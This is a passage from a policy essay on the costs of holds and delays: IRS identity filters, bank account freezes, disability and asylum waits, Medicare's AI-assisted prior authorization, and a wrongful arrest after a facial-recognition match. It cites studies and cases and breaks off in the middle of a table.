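The filters selected 2.6 million returns between January and 18 April 2026. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers, reports what happened to them in the *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026). The IRS released 269,000 returns using its own records, compared with 24,000 a year earlier. Another 887,000 filers had their returns released after proving their identity. The IRS confirmed 59,000 identity thefts. About 1.4 million returns, more than half of the total, were still unresolved at the end of the filing season.

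IRS managers told TIGTA that most people prove their identity online. The telephone line is for those who can't, or who have a question the website doesn't cover. It received 2.4 million calls during the season, and employees answered 19% of them. Callers who got through had waited 20 minutes on average. The IRS had started the season with about 74,000 employees, 27% fewer than a year before.

The Advocate notes that people who need individual help are often elderly or disabled, speak limited English, or have no reliable internet access. If so, the people who wait longest under the automated system are those least able to manage the delay.

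The IRS sends one letter and doesn't follow up. Someone who misses it can check the online refund tracker, but for a suspended return the tracker usually shows a general message that doesn't explain why processing stopped or whether the filer needs to act. Taxpayers checked the tracker about 346 million times during the season, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026).

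Even after a return passes the identity check, separate filters that look for false income or tax withholding can delay it further. From January to mid-April 2026, these filters stopped about 218,000 returns. The IRS had cleared 28% of them by the end of that period, down from 42% a year earlier.

About 1.1 million taxpayers received their refunds late in the 2026 season, after an average wait of about five and a half weeks. Refunds normally take up to three weeks for electronic returns and six for paper ones. The 2026 figures cover every reason for suspending a return, including arithmetic mistakes and name changes after marriage, so they don't measure the identity filters alone. They also exclude anyone still waiting when the count ended, who may well have the longest waits. In the full 2025 fiscal year, 3.6 million people received late refunds, after an average of seven weeks for electronic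 filers and fourteen for paper filers.

### When the thief files first

Identity theft victims are in a different queue from filers whose own returns set off a filter. Those filers can usually get their returns processed by proving who they are. A theft victim typically tries to file and finds that the IRS already has a return in their name. They then have to send an affidavit and a paper return, and the IRS pays no refund until an employee has resolved the case.

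This took an average of 600 days in the 2026 fiscal year up to April, down from 676 days in 2024 and 630 in 2025. More than 500,000 victims were waiting.

The IRS has 500,000 open cases and a 600-day wait. If the backlog is roughly stable, Little's law implies that the agency closes about 830 cases a day, or 5,800 a week. The victims' unit has the equivalent of 1,321 full-time employees, so each closes four or five cases a week. An average case probably takes about one day of somebody's work, and the victim spends most of the rest of the 600 days in the queue.

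The Advocate does not know whether the cause is too few staff or poor procedures, but answering telephones clearly takes time from the unit's other work. Its employees spent 15% of their hours on calls during the filing season. Across IRS customer service, the same people answer calls and work through cases, so the agency must choose how to divide their time. In the 2023 season they spent nearly 1.3 million hours waiting for the phone to ring, enough time to close more than 1.5 million cases. The Advocate calls these hours wasted, but having staff free to answer kept callers' waits short. Moving staff to casework therefore shifts some of the waiting from people with open cases to callers.

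The IRS division that serves taxpayers cites victims' long wait to defend the filters. It told TIGTA that proving one's identity is less of a burden than dealing with a fraudulent return that has already been processed. The argument is strong because each theft a filter stops may keep someone out of the 20-month queue. But the IRS's own backlog causes much of the harm to victims. If they got their refunds in two months, the case for stopping thirteen legitimate filers per confirmed theft would be much weaker.

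### Frozen bank accounts

A held refund is money that the filer was expecting. A frozen bank account may contain everything the customer has to live on.

Examiners at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found several unfair practices in how banks and prepaid card companies treated customers after freezing their accounts (CFPB, *Supervisory Highlights*, 2024). Some institutions did not tell customers that their accounts were blocked. Others told customers to write by post but did not say what information would unfreeze the account. Some dropped or blocked most calls from phone numbers linked to frozen accounts, so the people best placed to explain a transaction often could not get through. Some customers went without their money for weeks or months.

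Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The bureau found these practices met the test. Customers had no reason to expect that their activity would trigger a freeze, and the institutions then withheld the information they needed to end it. The institutions said they would notify customers automatically and let them challenge a freeze by phone. The bureau doesn't name the institutions or say how many customers were affected, so we can't tell from its findings how common the problem is.

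New Zealand's banking ombudsman handled a complaint from a customer it calls Isabel, whose bank's fraud system flagged two of her cryptocurrency purchases. After the first, for $1,000 on 13 July 2025, the bank blocked her card and internet banking and texted her. She replied promptly, spoke to an employee the next morning and got her access back. The second was for $2,000 on 9 August. She confirmed it by phone, and the bank told her it would restore her access. Later that day it blocked her again and emailed her that it was investigating. She asked how to access her money and heard nothing until 14 August, after she had lodged a complaint. She said she could not pay for essentials in the meantime.

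In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026), the ombudsman considered both sets of questions about the purchases reasonable, since people who buy cryptocurrency are frequent targets of scams, but criticised how the bank communicated. In a call of almost half an hour, the employee explained only near the end that the bank suspected a scam. The email did not tell Isabel how to reach her money. The bank had offered her $250 and raised this to $500.

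No fraud model was involved when a bank froze all three accounts of a customer called Richard. He had moved $2,000 to the bank from the account of a company he helped to run, which was held elsewhere. His fellow directors objected, and the company's bank reported the payments as unauthorised. Richard promptly sent his own bank evidence that this was a dispute between directors, but it took 16 days to lift the freeze and then held the last $360 of the disputed money for seven more weeks. According to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank too slow to unfreeze accounts after receiving information about dispute* (2025), the bank's terms allowed it to freeze two of the accounts but not the third, which had nothing to do with the money. The ombudsman recommended $4,000 in compensation for the stress and inconvenience, which had affected his health and his business.

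Some cases last much longer. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, October 2026) reported that Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, was suing Bank of America. Horn alleges in the lawsuit that the bank closed his business's account with about $50,000 in it, that he has been unable to get the money for 18 months, and that this nearly ruined the business.

Customers whose accounts are frozen can wait months to find out what went wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* describes the case of Atilio Andrade, who runs a small money-transfer business in Valencia. His bank blocked his accounts without explanation, and the next bank froze his new ones almost immediately. After months of asking, he learned that the second bank had wrongly listed his business as a currency exchange, a category that banks consider high-risk. He fought for two years. The first bank denied using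 artificial intelligence to close accounts. When reporters produced its compliance documents, it acknowledged using algorithms but said a person always made the final decision. AlgorithmWatch could not establish whether an algorithm had caused the closure.

A human reviewer may not release the money quickly, because the reviewer's incentives differ from the customer's. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, told AlgorithmWatch that investigators prefer to be cautious in case money laundering is later uncovered and they are blamed. Fines for weak controls can reach billions, whereas keeping a legitimate customer waiting leads to a complaint and perhaps, as in Isabel's case, a $500 cost to the bank.

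### How a few weeks without money can do lasting harm

Many people waiting for refunds have almost no savings, so a month's delay can hurt them much more than it would someone with savings. The Tax Policy Center's *Cash-Constrained Families Will Have To Wait For EITC and Child Credit Refunds* describes low-income American parents who file early to claim tax credits. Nearly four in five had faced financial hardship, and more than half had $2,000 or less for an emergency.

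A delay can bring other charges besides a late fee on the rent. An automatic payment may overdraw the account, or bounce if the account is frozen, and the customer may owe a fee for that too. Suppose a family has promised $900 of its refund to the landlord, and the refund doesn't come. They borrow the $900 for two weeks at a fee of $135. When the loan falls due they still have no refund, so they pay another $135 to renew it. Two weeks later the refund arrives in full, and the tax agency's records show no loss. The family is $270 poorer. (These figures are invented.)

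A missed payment can also lead to losses larger than any fee. *Delaying Tax Refunds Hurts Hardworking Families*, by the anti-poverty group CLASP, describes how a late refund can lead to a missed car payment, the loss of the car, and then the loss of a job that the person can no longer get to. This chain of events is plausible, but CLASP argues for it without measuring it. The paper also cites Matthew Desmond's book *Evicted*, which found that evictions fell in February as families used their tax credits to pay overdue rent. A shop with a frozen account that cannot pay its suppliers or receive money has little to sell, and customers who go elsewhere may not return when the bank lifts the freeze.

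The best evidence comes from a US rule that delayed refunds for millions of families. Since 2017, the law has required the IRS to hold refunds for anyone who claims the Earned Income Tax Credit or the Additional Child Tax Credit until at least 15 February, to give it time to check their wages. Both credits go mainly to lower-income workers and can be large. A single parent of three who earned $15,000 in 2019 could receive $6,557 from the Earned Income Tax Credit alone. Before the rule, electronic filers usually got their refunds within seven to ten days. In 2017, filing opened on 23 January, and the IRS told these families not to expect refunds before the week of 27 February. The earliest filers could wait three or four weeks longer than before, and the average delay was about two weeks.

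In *The Impact of Tax Refund Delays on the Experience of Hardship*, Kondratjeva, Roll and colleagues (2022) studied how the hold affected families. They combined tax records with surveys of low-income people who used a free online filing service, and compared how hardship changed from 2016 to 2017 among early and later filers. Only early filers in 2017 faced the hold. If hardship rose more among early filers, the hold is the likely reason, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The researchers found that people filed at about the same times in both years, so the groups remained comparable.

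Food insecurity rose among early filers relative to later ones, and the effect appeared larger in households with more fragile finances. This is stronger evidence than a complaint or a survey of worried taxpayers because it comes from comparing what happened to people who faced the delay with what happened to people who didn't.

Spending data support this. Kondratjeva and colleagues summarise work by Federal Reserve economists who tracked card and electronic payments. Families who claimed the credit spent much more in the week that refunds went out and somewhat more for two weeks after that. The economists found no sign that families had brought purchases forward in expectation of the money. Part of the spending went to grocery stores and restaurants, so some families may have been putting off buying food. The main finding of Maag's *Delaying Tax Refunds Constrains Spending On Daily Living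 Expenses* is that purchases came later when the refunds did.

Families also borrowed against their expected refunds. These loans almost quadrupled between 2016 and 2017, though Kondratjeva and colleagues caution that marketing by tax preparation firms may explain some of the rise. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that more than 1.5 million taxpayers took free short-term loans from these firms. Taxpayers who didn't qualify may have turned to expensive payday loans. The Center also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the delays could have cut consumer spending that February by roughly $20 billion.

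A 2016 survey suggests that even a one-week delay in a tax refund can harm some families. It asked early filers how a delay would affect them and varied the length of the delay at random. Of those asked about one week, 31% expected at least some harm to their finances, compared with more than half of those asked about three or four weeks. These answers are predictions, and they don't measure how severe the harm would be.

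An unexpected account freeze is probably worse than the 2017 refund delay because it can also cut off wages and savings. The IRS had at least announced the delay in advance, although 91% of the early filers in the survey had heard nothing about it.

### The case for slowing payments down

Most of the evidence so far concerns people harmed by holds, but Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* that banks should slow more payments down. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia published the article, though the views are the researchers' own. The article opens with an employee in Hong Kong who wired a large sum to fraudsters after a video call in which the faces and voices of senior colleagues were faked. Wire fraud used to take two or three days of emails, but a scheme with faked voices or video often takes less than 90 minutes, and the money is then hard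 to recover. In 2024, 22% of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of what they had lost to payment fraud, down from 41% the year before.

The researchers conclude that banks need time more than perfect predictions. When the software's prediction is uncertain, it should slow the payment so that a person can judge it. An employee would call the customer on a number the bank already has, never the one in the request. The call would add about three minutes. Large legitimate payments that now take a few minutes might take 15 to 20, and the researchers accept that some customers will be unhappy.

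They point to Britain, where cases of fraudsters tricking people into sending money fell by 20% in 2024, after banks had invested in detecting and interrupting suspicious payments. But losses fell by only 2%, and the figures don't separate the effect of delaying payments from that of better detection.

In the figures below, only a small share of the held money was going to thieves, though that share should be sizeable if holds protect customers.

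| Hold | Confirmed fraudulent | Found legitimate | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS identity filters, 2024 | 4% | 55% | 41% |
| IRS identity filters, 2026, to 18 April | 2% | 44% | 53% |
| IRS hold on tax-credit refunds, 2019 | 0.03% | – | – |
| Hypothetical bank in Jagtiani and colleagues | about 10% | about 90% | – |

The low figure for 2019 comes from a hold that covered everyone who claimed the credits, whether or not anything looked wrong. By 15 February, the IRS had delayed 10.7 million returns worth almost $58 billion. Eight days later, it had identified 3,529 as fraudulent and blocked $12.2 million. About 3,000 households had waited for each fraudulent return, and the hold had saved about $1.14 per household. These figures leave out fraud the IRS found later and any the rule deterred. Congress had a real problem to solve, since about a quarter of payments under the main credit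 were improper. But improper payments include honest mistakes, and the fraud the IRS had caught by then was a tiny part of them.

A short hold can be justified even when few of the held payments are fraudulent. Suppose that nine out of ten held payments are legitimate, as at the hypothetical bank. If each customer waits 20 minutes, the nine legitimate customers lose a total of three hours for every fraud the bank stops, and most people would probably accept that. If each waits five days, as Isabel did, the total is 45 days, even though the filter is equally accurate. Jagtiani and colleagues make a good case for a pause of minutes, but their reasoning doesn't justify a freeze of weeks.

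Longer holds are most justified when a scammer is deceiving the customer. A quick call works if a thief is impersonating the customer, because the real customer will say that the payment isn't theirs. But a customer who trusts a scammer will confirm the payment, and may have been coached on what to say. Isabel's bank worried about this, and changing someone's mind can take more than three minutes. Even so, the bank could have stopped the cryptocurrency purchase without cutting off her money for food and bills.

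The pause also stays short only if a reviewer is free. The hypothetical bank gets 800 alerts a day and spends 15 minutes on each, which is 200 hours of work. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant that groups and summarises alerts could halve the number that need a person and cut the time for each to nine minutes, which would leave 60 hours of work. They also warn that the cost of banks' fraud operations often rises by 10 to 15% in the first six to twelve months, partly because false positives increase at first. If a bank starts holding more payments before its reviewers have spare time, many of its 20-minute pauses will become much longer.

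## Delayed benefits and medical approvals

A family that waits seven weeks for a tax refund normally gets all of it, and an agency that approves a benefit claim late often pays a lump sum for the months it missed. The evidence suggests that delay still harms claimants much more than the loss of interest would. Much of that evidence needs careful reading, though, because people who wait a long time usually differ from people who get a quick answer.

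### Slow examiners and fast ones

Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) pays a monthly benefit to American workers who can no longer work because of illness or injury. An examiner in a state office reads the medical and work records and makes the first decision. Applicants who earn more than about $1,000 a month before the final decision will lose the claim, because earnings that high count as proof that they can work. Most applicants therefore stay out of work while they wait, including those who could do some work.

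Comparing quick cases with slow ones would make waiting look less harmful than it is. The sickest applicants tend to get the fastest approvals, because their conditions clearly match the agency's list, and they are also the least likely to work afterwards.

Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015), in *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, studied just over a million people who received a first decision on a disability claim in 2005, using a database that recorded which examiner handled each claim. Within an office, claims are assigned to examiners almost at random, after accounting for the type of condition and a few other details such as a flag for terminal illness. The average time per claim differs by 1.9 months between examiners near the slow end and those near the fast end, and differences in their cases and locations explain less than half of the variation. Slow examiners approve about the same share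 of claims as fast ones (the correlation between speed and approval rate is only 0.016). Two similar applicants can therefore have the same chance of approval but different waits, depending on their examiner.

For each applicant, the researchers calculated how long the examiner took on average over everyone else's claims, so that a difficult case would not make its own examiner look slow. An examiner who was one month slower lengthened the total wait by 0.53 months and lowered the share of applicants in work three years later, defined as earning at least $1,000 a year, by 0.23 percentage points. That is a loss of about 0.44 points for each month of waiting. The full calculation, which also accounts for who ended up receiving benefits, gives a loss of 0.47 points and $133 a year in average earnings per month of waiting. Only 24% of applicants were in work by this definition.

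The effect had shrunk by the sixth year but had not disappeared. A first decision that took 2.1 months longer (one standard deviation) cut earnings by $178 a year, or 5.1%. It also cut the share of people doing substantial work, defined as earning more than about $12,000 a year, by 0.36 percentage points, or 3.5%. The second result is weaker, because chance alone would produce an estimate that large almost one time in ten.

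Back payment does not make up for the wages that applicants lose by waiting. An applicant who wins late can receive up to 17 months of back-dated benefits, without interest, so Autor and colleagues reckon that early and late winners receive benefits of nearly the same value. The late winners still earned less for years afterwards. Even among people approved at the first decision, who waited less than four months on average, each extra month of waiting reduced annual earnings by $131 in the sixth year.

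### A test with a five-month waiting period

Slow examiners might harm applicants in ways unrelated to time out of work, for example by being careless or discouraging them. The researchers could check this because SSDI's rules bar applicants from receiving benefits, or doing substantial work, during the first five months after a disability begins. An applicant approved in the third month therefore can't start benefits any sooner than one approved in the fourth. If delay does harm by keeping people out of work, extra time should matter only when it runs past the five months.

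About a quarter of the people approved at the first decision got that decision before their five-month waiting period ended. An extra month of processing within the waiting period had an effect of about 0.05 points on employment two years later, which is indistinguishable from zero. An extra month after the waiting period lowered employment by 0.53 points. Carelessness or discouragement would probably have shown up in both groups, so the test makes time out of work a much more convincing explanation.

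The study relies on differences of weeks or a few months in waiting time at the first stage, whereas the average applicant waited 14.1 months in all, mostly because so many appealed. Autor and colleagues multiply their monthly estimate by 14.1 and get a loss of $1,875 a year, or 46% of average earnings three years on. This assumes that the fourteenth month does as much harm as the fourth, which they can't confirm from their data. The estimates for people who never won benefits are too imprecise to rule out no effect. The study also leaves out about 108,000 applicants who died within two years, and it measures work and wages but not debt, hunger or health. It doesn't show whether applicants lost skills, lost interest in working, or met employers who distrusted a long gap.

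These waits were for ordinary human decisions, not referrals by a machine. They are still relevant to such referrals because in both cases the applicant has neither a benefit nor a full wage until somebody decides. A month out of work probably does similar damage whether a clerk or an algorithm put the claim in the queue. The comparison is closest for referrals that last months and discourage people from working. A referral that adds two days to a claim may do no lasting harm, especially if nothing would have been paid for those days anyway.

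### Waiting for asylum

Asylum seekers can lose years to waiting. In *When lives are put on hold*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence (2016) found that among refugees who applied in Switzerland between 1994 and 2004, an additional year of waiting lowered later employment by 4 to 5 percentage points, a drop of 16 to 23% from the average rate. These refugees waited 665 days on average, according to *Lives on Hold*, a summary by the team's own research group, the Immigration Policy Lab. While they waited, they lived in temporary housing on subsistence-level support, and the law restricted their right to work.

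The Swiss study also relies on chance differences in waiting time. Caseworkers tended to let applications from the same country pile up and then decide them in a batch, so someone who just missed a batch could wait much longer than a compatriot who had arrived at almost the same time. The study compared refugees of the same origin who had entered in the same week, and adjusted for age, gender, religion and the canton where they lived.

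Hainmueller and colleagues found much the same effect for men and women, young and old, and refugees from different regions. They took this as a sign that waiting discourages people rather than eroding their skills. A simpler explanation is that someone who waits a year longer has had a year less to find a job. Hvidtfeldt, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *An estimate of the effect of waiting time*, were the first to separate this lost time from the effect of waiting itself, using records of 14,528 refugees in Denmark. The refugees' employment rate rose by about 3.6 percentage points for each year after they received a residence permit, so an extra year of waiting lowered employment by 3.6 points through lost time. The experience of waiting raised it by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, making the total loss 3.2 points. The researchers do not make a firm causal claim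 because they could not rule out hidden differences between people who waited for different lengths of time.

A study in Sweden found a similar result. Asylum decisions there had long taken about 180 days, but a rise in applications more than doubled the wait within a few months of 2014. *Limbo or Leverage?* (Åslund, Engdahl and Rosenqvist, 2022) compared similar people who applied before and after the jump. Each added month of waiting reduced total earnings over the first four years by 2.3%. Yet prescriptions and hospital records showed no harm to health, and people who had waited longer did better than those with shorter waits at the same point after receiving asylum. While waiting, they could learn some Swedish and prepare for work. They were also allowed to take jobs, although the authorities recorded only 494 asylum seekers in work in 2015.

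German evidence suggests otherwise. Marbach, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2017) studied a court ruling that led Germany to shorten its ban on work for new asylum seekers. Five years later, refugees who had been banned from working for seven months longer had an employment rate about 20 percentage points lower, and the gap took up to ten years to close. Seven lost months alone can't plausibly explain so large a gap, so being barred from work may do further damage, although it apparently didn't in Denmark, where asylum seekers couldn't work either.

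This dispute matters less to the person waiting than to researchers. Refugees get no back pay for wages they weren't free to earn. The wait also costs the state money. The Swiss team roughly estimates that cutting it by 66 days would gain the state more than 5 million francs through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue, according to a press release from idw, a German-language science news service.

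### When unemployment pay comes late

A delay of a few weeks can affect a household's spending long before it affects anyone's career. In 2020 the JPMorgan Chase Institute, a research group within the American bank, studied customers who lost their jobs in the first weeks of the pandemic. It compared 19,708 households whose wages stopped at about the same time but whose unemployment pay began at the end of March, in late April or in late May.

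Households that received benefits immediately barely cut their spending compared with people who still had jobs. For the rest, spending fell by about 2.25% for each week of delay, and those who waited longest had cut spending by about 20% by the time the first payment came. Spending then rose sharply. Some of that rise may have been purchases that households had postponed, but later spending can't make up for skipped meals.

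The delays were not random, as they largely were with the disability examiners. Households with late payments may have had more complicated claims or lived in states with slower offices, and might have cut back for reasons other than the delay. The sample also leans towards people who could cope, because it includes only customers with fairly steady past incomes who received benefits by direct deposit, while most American claimants at the time were paid on prepaid cards. The institute thinks poorer households would have cut back more. A later JPMorgan Chase Institute analysis of over two million job losses supports this, with the sharpest cuts among households with little cash. The people in ID.me's video queue during the same pandemic were waiting for this kind of payment.

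### Deaths and bankruptcies during an appeal

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied appeals by people who had been refused disability benefits. Its report, *Social Security Disability* (2020), found that 109,725 people died before receiving a final decision on appeals filed between the 2008 and 2019 fiscal years. That is about 1.2% of some nine million appeals. Between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 people, or 1.3% of those appealing, went bankrupt while they waited.

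These counts don't measure the effect of waiting. GAO had no information on causes of death and did not try to establish whether a pending appeal had contributed to a bankruptcy. People who apply for disability benefits are often already seriously ill and short of money. In the same years, another 45,000 applicants went bankrupt before they applied, and 90,000 did so after their final decision. The death rate among people waiting for a hearing was about two and a half times that of the general population, but about a quarter of the rate among people who had recently been approved. The agency tends to approve the most severely ill first, so these comparisons mostly reflect how ill the people in each group already were.

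Back payment comes too late for some applicants. Half of the people who claimed in 2015 and then appealed waited more than 839 days from their claim to the end of the appeal. About 49% of appeals that had finished by 2019 succeeded. When an applicant dies, the family can continue the appeal and may collect the back-dated money, but the applicant has spent their last months without it. Nearly 45% of those who went bankrupt were also eventually found to be entitled to benefits. Some programmes keep paying existing beneficiaries during an appeal, and claimants have gone to court over long delays, but neither helps a new applicant who needs money this month.

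### Asking permission to treat a patient

Medical approvals are more like the machine referrals in the earlier sections. Under *prior authorization*, a doctor asks an insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. A reviewer compares the request and the patient's records with the insurer's coverage rules. Where software does the first screening, it can approve requests that plainly meet the rules, and a clinician may have to review the rest. If the insurer denies a request, the doctor can resubmit it or appeal.

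Private insurers routinely use prior authorization. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) explains that traditional Medicare, the US government's own insurance for older and disabled people, has rarely done so. That changed in January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers 13 services, including knee arthroscopy for arthritis and steroid injections for back pain. Six private companies review the requests with the help of artificial intelligence.

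Hanson writes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a clinician must review every denial. This is a sensible way to prevent wrongful automatic refusals, but it means that only the cases the software would refuse have to wait for a person. A doctor can legally go ahead with treatment without approval, but has no assurance that Medicare will pay, so most patients probably wait.

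CMS wants contractors to answer prior authorization requests within 72 hours. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of agency records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing. Internal status reports from the experiment's first months show that contractors missed the target for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports that between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable denials.

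Staff of Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator for Washington who opposes the trial, gathered figures from 16 hospitals through the state's hospital association and reported that patients were waiting two to four times as long to complete the procedures the trial covers. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* gives the report's figures for the University of Washington's hospitals, where nearly 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections. Urgent approvals there used to take one day and standard ones three. Under WISeR, the average for both rose to between 15 and 20 days. Becker's ASC's *Physicians vs. prior authorization*, a trade round-up, also describes the senator's report but puts the new wait at 10 to 15 days. CMS had clearly expected shorter waits. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency explains that it opened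 the system ten days before the first treatments that needed approval, to leave time for processing and scheduling.

### Doctors' complaints and contractors' figures

In March, doctors in Ohio filled in a feedback form about Innovaccer, their state's contractor. One described watching three patients cry at the bedside while waiting to hear about spinal surgery. Another had cases waiting more than six weeks and had to cancel surgery. These answers show how bad a wait can be, but they can't show how common such waits are, because people with a bad experience are the most likely to fill in a form like this, and doctors and hospitals lose income when a procedure is late.

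The contractors' figures are better for measuring frequency, but they cover only the time to a decision. A refusal on the second day meets the 72-hour target, although the patient may then spend weeks on a new request or an appeal. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The hospitals' figures run until the patient has had the procedure, so they include much of this extra time.

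It is hard to say how much the artificial intelligence or the human review caused the delays. EFF notes that little is known about the companies' software, and the records contain many ordinary technical problems. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its system was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready. Some problems, such as a contractor being unable to process its mail, would cause delays with or without an algorithm.

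The companies have little financial reason to hurry. They earn money on requests they refuse unless the patient wins on appeal, so they are still paid when a patient gives up. CMS adjusts their pay for accuracy and speed, but a low score reduces it by only 5 to 10%.

Patients may be better off without some of the care that WISeR delays, which is a reason to refuse that care but not to make patients wait three weeks for treatment that the reviewer then approves. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026), a critical commentary, acknowledges that Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order too many. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), federal officials say that prior authorization helps to reduce fraud and contain costs. A patient who doesn't need an operation may even benefit from a long wait.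 Private insurers have accepted some of the complaints about prior authorization. Fifty of them pledged in 2025 to limit their use of it, but *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* (MacEachern, 2026) reports that patients and doctors were still complaining almost a year later.

### When treatment itself comes late

Most of the services in WISeR treat pain or disability rather than an immediate threat to life, but an agency planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among possible additions.

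*Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* combines 20 studies of bowel cancer and compares patients by how late their treatment began. The death rate at any given time was 12% higher after a four-week delay, 24% higher after eight weeks and 39% higher after twelve. If delay caused these differences, and 30 out of 100 patients would die within five years when treated promptly, then 33 would die after a four-week delay and 39 after a twelve-week one.

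The link between treatment delay and death may not be wholly causal. It was weaker for deaths from the cancer itself, where chance could explain it. *Trends, Disparities, and Outcomes in Time to Treatment Initiation*, a study of bowel cancer in younger patients, found that delay was associated with a 44% higher five-year death rate at stage 2 but a 16% lower one at stage 4, after adjusting for other differences. The lower rate at stage 4 is probably because doctors treat the patients in the worst condition first, just as disability examiners approve the sickest applicants first. Cancer patients are also not assigned to fast and slow hospitals at random.

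The link between delay and death also differs between diseases. *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* combines 15 studies and finds almost no difference in death rates for delays of up to twelve weeks. All of these studies count delay from any cause, so they don't show how many deaths prior authorization leads to. They suggest that a single time limit for all cancer approvals would be too long for some patients and needlessly strict for others.

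### How harm grows during a wait

The harm rate, *h*, was constant in the simplest version of the cost of delay. The evidence from benefits and medicine suggests at least four patterns:

| Pattern | How the harm builds up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Each day adds about the same | Back pain before an injection |
| Accelerating | Each week is worse than the one before | Spending cuts before unemployment pay arrives |
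| Late start | Nothing at first, then a steady loss | A disability claim within the five-month waiting period |
| Cliff | One large loss on a particular date | An eviction |

The unemployment figures show how quickly accelerating harm adds up. If spending drops by a further 2.25% of its normal level each week, the shortfall is 2.25% in the first week, 4.5% in the second, and so on. After *n* weeks the total is

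2.25% × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 2.25% × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

of a normal week's spending. That comes to 22.5% after four weeks and 81% after eight. The households in the study had been spending up to about $1,500 a week, so the totals are roughly $340 and $1,200. Doubling the wait makes the loss more than three and a half times as large.

The relative death rate for bowel cancer rises more steadily with delay. It increases by 12, 12 and 15 percentage points over three successive four-week delays, and the estimates are too uncertain to tell whether the last increase is really larger.

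The pattern determines whether an average wait is a useful measure. Suppose office A decides every claim in exactly 20 days. Office B decides three-quarters of its claims in 10 days and the rest in 50, so its average is also 20. With invented harms, the average loss per claimant is:

| Harm | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| $20 a day | $400 | $400 |
| A daily loss that grows by $2 each day | $400 | $700 |
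| $20 a day, starting after day 15 | $100 | $175 |
| Eviction on day 30, costing $3,000 | $0 | $750 |

The two offices do equally well only when harm accumulates steadily. In the other three rows, the slowest quarter of office B's cases accounts for most or all of its harm, which the average wait doesn't show. But more even waits aren't always better. If the eviction were on day 15, office A would be too late for every claimant, at a cost of $3,000 each, while office B would still prevent eviction for three-quarters of its claimants.

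Rules for ordering a queue also fail at cliffs, where harm arrives all at once. The generalised cμ rule ranks cases by how fast harm is currently building up. A tenant who will lose their home on Friday but is managing until then has a harm rate of nearly zero on Thursday, so the rule leaves the claim near the bottom of the queue. By Saturday, a quick decision can no longer prevent the loss. The reviewer needs to know the date in advance, which usually means somebody has to ask the claimant when the rent is due.

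## Detention while an automated flag is checked

Someone in jail can lose a home, a job and a car within weeks and can do little to prevent it, whereas a tenant whose benefits are held up can still call the benefit office before the rent is due.

Software can keep a person locked up through a mistaken face match or a risk score. In face matching, a program compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a large collection of photos and returns people who look similar. Police mistake one of them for the culprit, and that person stays in jail until somebody checks. A risk score is a number, based on details such as criminal history, that predicts whether an arrested person will miss court or be arrested again. Someone with a low score may go home at once, while everyone else waits in custody for a judge.

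When face recognition software suggests a name, police should wait to decide on an arrest until a detective has investigated, and the person should stay free in the meantime. If police make the arrest first, the person is held while the match is checked.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity documents to defraud several banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had bought access to Clearview AI, a search tool with billions of photos from the internet, and ran the picture from a fake ID through it. The search produced "a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", Sottile reports for CNN in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. Lipps, a grandmother who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee, says she had never been to North Dakota.

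The search used the photo on a fake ID, which may not show the person carrying it, so even a perfect match would not have shown who was in the bank. The banks' cameras had filmed that person, and Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photos, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). West Fargo's detectives charged nobody because they thought they had too little evidence.

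Fargo's police sent their file to the prosecutor on 2 June. On 1 July the prosecutor charged Lipps, and a judge signed a warrant. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) quotes Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, defending this as "the criminal justice system at work". A detective, a prosecutor and a judge had all reviewed the case before her arrest. But the prosecutor and the judge relied on the detective's file, and they could easily have missed what it left out. Lipps alleges that police presented the match as a positive identification, although Clearview requires its users to treat matches as leads, according to Fox News' *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026).

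Officers arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July, while she was looking after a neighbour's four children. She left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days later. Coen reproduces the police department's dates, which show roughly what she was waiting for.

| Period in 2025 | Days | Jail | What she was waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
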